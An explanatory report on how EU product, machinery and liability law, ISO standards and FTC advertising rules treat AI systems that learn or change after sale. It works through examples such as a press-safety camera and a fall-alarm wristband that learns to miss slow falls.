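A high-risk system sold before the new rules apply generally stays outside them unless its design changes significantly later. Suppose a hospital buys version D in June 2028 and it keeps learning after the rules start to apply in August. The maker could argue that the design has not changed, because it includes the learning procedure. A regulator could reply that by 2030 the hospital is using different software from what it bought. The exemption for planned changes does not settle this, because it depends on an initial assessment under the AI Act that the older product never had. The maker would have a stronger argument if it had set limits on the learning before the sale and could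 show that the software had stayed within them.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation lists products that need special assessment procedures. Part A of the list contains six categories that a notified body must assess. Four of these are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) summarizes another as safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The last is machinery with embedded systems of the same kind.

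The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety component as one that is sold separately to perform a safety function, whose failure would endanger people, and that the machine can run without. A camera for stopping machines is therefore a safety component if a company sells it separately, but an embedded system if a press maker builds it into a press. For such a press, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

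A handout from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, lists three procedures the maker can choose from. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, and the maker then checks its own production; the notified body can assess the maker's whole quality system; or it can examine every unit.

None of these texts settles whether a neural network that its maker trained and then froze is "self-evolving". The narrow reading covers only components that change after sale:

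1. "Self-evolving" describes behaviour that changes itself. A frozen network doesn't do this, and engineers carried out the training that produced it.
2. The regulation uses the same expression elsewhere for change after sale. IBF Solutions, which sells software for machine safety, quotes a passage requiring makers to assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour.
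3. If training alone were enough, "self-evolving" would add little to "using machine learning approaches".
4. The listing therefore covers a component only if its behaviour can go on changing after it reaches the market.

The broad reading covers any safety component whose behaviour came from training:

1. Part A is meant for products whose risks are serious and hard for makers to assess alone. The regulation's criteria for adding products to it include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies.
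2. Frozen networks present the same difficulty. KAN's *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), from a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, notes that designers often can't explain why such a system behaved as it did, even afterwards. DGUV Forum (2025) reports that classical methods can't rigorously prove an AI system safe, although the system is deterministic at its core.
3. A network's behaviour develops from data during training, instead of coming from rules that a programmer wrote.
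4. The listing therefore covers trained components whether or not they are still learning.

Some testing organisations favour the broad reading. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that explicitly includes training before use. It attributes the listing to such systems' data dependency, opacity and autonomy, and the first two apply equally to frozen networks. Intertek (2025) sets out both readings and concludes that the regulation generally covers frozen models too. Both organisations offer related assessment services, so they would gain business from the broad reading, though that doesn't make it wrong.

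### Drafting history and official guidance

The drafting history partly supports each side. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) would include machinery with AI systems that "fulfil a safety function" on the high-risk list, without requiring those systems to evolve. It also raised the concern that manufacturers might be unable to assess machine-learning applications fully before sale. That concern applies to frozen networks, and the proposal listed it separately from the problem of software updates changing a machine's behaviour after sale.

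The final law replaced "AI systems" with the longer phrase about self-evolving behaviour. Lawmakers may have meant to narrow the category, and may also have wanted to avoid the term "AI system" while they were still negotiating its definition in the AI Act.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but the guide has not settled the question either. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that four chapters had appeared, none of them on AI. The group writing the guide had not yet fully approved its draft on AI safety functions. Officials noted at the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, so even a finished chapter would not bind anyone.

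The narrow reading is stronger. An evolution that is foreseeable at the time of sale has not happened yet, and the same expression should normally have the same meaning throughout a law. The broad reading also treats training as something the component does to itself, although engineers start and stop it. Intertek argues that a frozen network shows evolved behaviour because it can respond to patterns that were not in its training data. But nobody would call a light curtain self-evolving because it stops a machine when a hand it has never detected before breaks its beams.

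The safety argument for checking frozen networks is sound, but the Commission can act on it by adding new categories to Part A, without broadening the term. Relying on the narrow reading is still risky for makers, because the Court also considers a law's purpose, and a notified body may apply the broad reading in the meantime.

### A camera that stops a press

Suppose a camera monitors the opening of a metal press and signals the press to stop when a neural network detects a hand in the image. Together, the camera and the press take 0.2 seconds to react and stop. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in that time, so the camera has to detect it at least that far from the moving parts.

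The camera's legal position depends partly on another entry in the regulation, in Part B of the list, which covers devices that detect people in order to protect them, whether or not they use AI. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) explains that makers of Part B products may assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

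| Camera | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Part B: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything | Part A: notified body always |
| Retrained by its maker | Part B, because each version is frozen in use | Part A: notified body always |
| Learning on site | Part A: notified body always | Part A: notified body always |

**The frozen camera** is the easiest to test. If it detects every hand in 30,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one hand in 10,000 under the same conditions. At ten seconds a trial, this would take about 83 hours. The result would stay valid for that version, but it wouldn't cover lighting or gloves that the trials left out.

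The two readings currently give the same result for this camera. EUROGIP notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, so the maker would need a notified body even under Part B. The dispute will matter more once suitable standards exist, because the narrow reading would then let the maker assess the camera without a notified body.

Any certificate the maker already holds under the old directive stays valid until it expires. The camera must still meet any new requirements on AI, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

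**The retrained camera** needs new tests for each version. Suppose the maker trains a new network that recognises gloved hands better but takes 0.05 seconds longer to respond. The hand now travels 40 centimetres before the press stops, so a camera mounted for the old distance would respond too late. The maker must tell the notified body about changes that could affect whether a certified product still complies.

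Installing the new network would not normally be a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require certain further protective measures. Installing a network that the factory had retrained itself could meet all three conditions, for example if the press then needed an additional light curtain linked to its safety controls. In that case, the factory would take on the manufacturer's duties.

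**The camera that learns on site** falls into Part A on either reading. It must also meet a stricter requirement in the regulation's safety annex, which forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. Suppose the press keeps stopping for a worker's dark gloves, and the operator marks each stop as a false alarm. The camera could learn to ignore dark gloves even when there are hands inside them. If it updated itself every night, there would also be no time to test each version for 83 hours.

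A safer design would keep the original frozen network alongside the learning one and stop the press if either detected a hand. Learning could then add stops but never remove one, as long as the learning network did not slow the frozen one. But the camera could not learn to avoid the frozen network's false alarms, and reducing false alarms may be the main reason a factory wants it to learn.

The classification may also determine which future AI requirements apply. Under the AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A camera in Part A clearly needs one, but a frozen camera in Part B may not, because its maker may eventually be able to rely on standards instead. A recital in the Digital Omnibus suggests that a product can still contain high-risk AI when its maker has that option.

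If the camera is high-risk, the Commission must ensure that the new machinery requirements reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, including its duty on feedback loops. The Commission is not required to do the same for the AI Act's exemption for planned changes, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification will continue to apply.

### What the international standards mean by continuous learning

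ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines continuous learning as ongoing incremental training while the AI system is in operation. It gives "lifelong learning" and "continual learning" as synonyms, though researchers use the latter more broadly. It defines retraining separately, as updating a trained model with different training data. Like the two EU laws, the standard does not require the system to get better.

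Functional safety standards, which deal with whether protective systems work when needed, don't resolve the dispute over "self-evolving". The 2010 edition of the main standard, IEC 61508, doesn't define continuous learning. However, its tables of software techniques advise against using AI to correct faults, and against software that reconfigures itself while running, at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety methods can deal with them. This classification fits the purpose behind the broad reading of "self-evolving", because a frozen network can also be hard to assess.

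IBF Solutions also points to ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 report on machine learning in machinery. It covers machines whose learning stays within specified limits but excludes AI in safety systems such as protective sensors, so it doesn't apply to the press camera.

| Camera | ISO/IEC 22989: continuous learning | AI Act: continues to learn | "Self-evolving", narrow | "Self-evolving", broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
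| Frozen | No | No | No | Yes |
| Retrained by its maker | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Learning on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning during installation, then frozen | No | Arguably | Probably | Yes |

The AI Act's phrase is therefore close to the ISO definition, while "self-evolving" is close to it only on the narrow reading. The camera in the last row shows why the match isn't exact. It spends two weeks learning what a particular press looks like, then stops before production starts. It does not learn continuously in ISO terms, because its training ends before operation begins. Under the AI Act, however, the relevant period starts when a product is placed on the market or put into service, whichever applies, and this camera learns after its maker has sold it. An examiner who saw only the factory version would not have tested the version that protects the workers. The maker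 would have to show that installation can't produce an unsafe camera, or test each camera again once it has stopped learning.

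## Advertising claims and product liability

An examiner can ask for a product's design documents, but most buyers have only the seller's description. Suppose a hospital buys version A of the head-scan software, which is frozen, because the maker calls it "self-learning". Staff may expect it to adjust to a new scanner by itself and not check whether its false alarms have risen. If the maker instead called version D "fixed", although its weights change after every confirmed diagnosis, the hospital might test it once and rely on that result for years, and an outside assessor might examine only one set of weights.

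US advertising law covers both mistakes. In the European Union, a new product liability law determines who pays when a product that changes after sale injures someone.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC's policy statement (1984), which still describes the rule, applies it to implied claims as well as stated ones. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. Safety claims need scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, according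 to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*.

A maker that advertises a claim in January and first tests it properly in June has broken the rule, even if the test supports the claim. The FTC may, however, consider the June result when it decides whether to sue or how strict an order to seek.

This timing is a problem for products that learn. If version D's maker advertises that the software "gets better at your hospital", the maker can't have tested the versions the hospital will be using next year, so its evidence has to come from earlier copies. Suppose it followed 40 hospitals for six months, and the software improved at 31 and got worse at nine. The maker could truthfully advertise those results, but an unqualified "gets better" would imply a gain that nearly a quarter of the hospitals did not get.

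"Fixed" is also an objective claim, so the maker would need evidence that nothing in the product, including its memory, changes during use.

### What the FTC has challenged

Evolv Technologies sold AI-based weapons scanners, which were in more than 800 US schools by late 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had advertised both few misses and few false alarms, but raising the sensitivity reduced misses and increased false alarms.

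The December 2024 court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or its use of AI without competent and reliable evidence. It also gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. Schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying could not cancel this way, presumably because they had already seen how the scanners performed. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

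IntelliVision's case involved a claim about how its software had learned. The company, which sold face recognition software mainly to other businesses, advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that the company trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. It also alleges that IntelliVision had no tests to support the zero-bias claim. Tests by NIST, the US standards agency, had found that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

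IntelliVision's slogan combined two claims that need different evidence. Training records can show how many faces the company used, but only a test can show whether the software is biased. The FTC charged the training claim as a misrepresentation in a separate count from the bias claims. This suggests that a seller could face a misrepresentation charge for calling a frozen product "self-learning" even if every accuracy figure in the advertisement were true. In January 2025, the FTC approved a final order that requires competent and reliable testing before IntelliVision makes claims about accuracy or bias.

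None of the FTC cases found for 2025 and 2026 depended on whether a product learned or improved in use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three deceptive AI marketing cases that the agency had filed since April 2025, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave.

The Workado case, like the IntelliVision case, concerned how a product had been trained. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained its detector of AI-written text to classify only academic writing, although the company advertised it for a wider range of material. Workado claimed 98% accuracy, but independent testing on general content found 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing if half the test texts were AI-written.

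Air AI advertised its conversational sales agent as having "infinite memory, perfect recall" and needing no training, according to the FTC's complaint as quoted in DLA Piper (2025). But the FTC says the 2026 settlement mainly concerned what buyers would earn and whether they could get refunds.

An earlier case, against accessiBe, comes closest to a claim of "self-updating". The company sold a tool that was supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. JD Supra's *FTC Targets Accessibility Overlays* quotes the company's claim that a new scan every 24 hours "ensures compliance even when web content is altered". The FTC alleged that the tool had failed on basic parts of some websites, such as menus and headings. In its 2025 final order, the FTC required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming continued compliance without evidence. A daily scan isn't evidence of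 learning, since a frozen program can process new content every day, but buyers were paying for a product that would keep up with changes.

The agency may have had little need to examine learning in these cases, because it is usually easier to show that a product missed a knife or misread a website than to show how its software changed.

### How EU liability law treats a product that learns

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules from a day later, which left products first sold on 9 December under neither law. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed that gap.

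The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless. Claims can cover death, injury, damaged private property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. If version D misses a bleed, the patient may have a claim under the directive, but the hospital cannot use it to recover lost income.

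A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including its labelling and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. An ability to learn does not by itself make a product defective. But according to a recital in the European Union's text, a maker remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A warning that "behaviour may change" would not be enough to avoid liability.

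Makers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose it if the defect comes from software they control, including machine-learning algorithms. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. It can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety, but not if it provided the update and the owner didn't install it.

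The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and a system's learning can count as one. However, the directive uses product safety law's definition of "substantial modification" where there is one. For products under the AI Act, the directive therefore also follows that Act's exemption for planned learning, restated in Recital 128.

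Suppose a product sold in January 2027 keeps learning within its documented limits. A person it injures in 2038 would usually be too late to claim, even if the dangerous change happened in 2037 and the maker could still update the software. Oddly, the claim would still be in time if the change had gone beyond those limits and counted as a substantial modification.

### Evidence a court can order

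People who claim compensation must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If they first show that the claim is plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. For a learning system, this could include saved versions, update logs, training data and test results, although EU law does not list specific records. Courts can also ask for technical evidence in a form that people can understand, and may have to protect trade secrets. According to a recital, a maker may have to create a new document from evidence it already holds.

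If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the maker has to disprove it. Honest gaps in the records are harder to deal with, because the duty covers only evidence at the maker's disposal. If a product overwrites its old weights every night, for example, the maker can't hand over last month's version. The court would also presume a defect if the product lacked logging that the law required. Otherwise, if the case is too technically complex to prove in the usual way, the injured person may need to show only that a defect was likely.

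### A fall alarm that learned the wrong lesson

Suppose a company sells a wristband that calls for help when its wearer falls. When the band goes on sale in March 2027, its software detects 76 of 80 recorded falls, including 36 of the 40 slow ones. The software updates its weights whenever the wearer confirms or cancels an alarm.

An 82-year-old woman buys a band that month. She often drops heavily into a low armchair, which sets off the alarm, and she cancels it each time. The band gradually learns to treat slow falls as harmless. In October 2028 she slides down a wall and breaks her hip. No alarm goes off, and she lies on the floor for nine hours, which damages her kidneys.

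Her lawyer asks for the band's update log and its factory software. An expert replays the same 80 recordings. The band's current software still detects all 40 hard falls but only 14 of the 40 slow ones, for a total of 54, compared with 76 for the factory version.

The company's defence that the band was safe when it left the factory should fail, because the company can still send updates and the defect is in the software. It makes no difference that no employee approved the new weights. The court must also consider that the band's purpose is to prevent harm and that it failed to do so. If the box said "gets smarter with every use", that would help her argue that buyers were entitled to expect the band to keep detecting falls at least as well as when it was new.

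The company could then argue that the woman taught the band to ignore falls. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but she used the cancel button as the company intended. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the band. That defence would be hard to sustain, since replaying 80 recordings revealed the defect. EU countries may also remove this defence in some circumstances.

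She would still have to show that the defect caused her injuries. The band did not cause the broken hip, but an alarm might have prevented the kidney damage. Once she has shown that the band was defective, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if damage of this kind is typical of such a defect.

The case would be less clear if the company could not update the band after selling it. The company's control might then have ended at the sale, and it could argue that the defect arose later. The woman's best reply would be that the defect was in the learning procedure, which let cancelled alarms erase the band's ability to detect slow falls. The band already had that procedure on the day it went on sale, even though it passed its test that day.

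### Three claims rewritten

In a more precise claim, the seller would tell buyers what changes in the system, who approves the changes and which test showed that they help. The following claims and figures are invented examples.

**"Gets smarter with every use"** would be almost impossible to support, because some uses will teach a product nothing or make it worse. The maker of a better-designed fall alarm could write:

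> "The band adjusts its fall-detection model after you confirm or cancel an alarm. No one approves individual changes, but the software undoes any change that makes the band miss more falls in a stored set of recordings. In a three-month trial, bands that learned averaged two false alarms a week, compared with four for identical bands with learning switched off. Both kinds detected 95% of falls in a separate test."

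The comparison with learning switched off matters because wearers may also change how they move once they know what sets off the alarm.

**"Self-updating"** could mean that software retrains itself or that its maker sends new versions, the confusion behind the report on GE HealthCare's radiotherapy software. For version C of the head-scan software, the maker could write:

> "Our engineers retrain this software every quarter. Our clinical staff approve each release, and your hospital decides whether to install it. The software does not learn from your scans between releases. On the same 2,000 held-out scans with bleeds, the current release found 1,860 and the previous one found 1,800. The false-alarm rate on scans without bleeds was 5% for both."

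**"Self-improving"** needs evidence of a gain as well as a description of the mechanism. The seller of a coding assistant could write:

> "The assistant rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores higher on an automatic test. No person approves each rewrite. The language model and the rewriting procedure stay the same. In three separate six-month runs, the assistant's success rate on 500 programming tasks that were not used to choose rewrites rose from 54% to between 60% and 64%."

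This wording is not a claim of recursive self-improvement, because the procedure that produces the rewrites never changes. The seller should also date the figures and keep repeating the test while it advertises them, because the assistant will keep changing.
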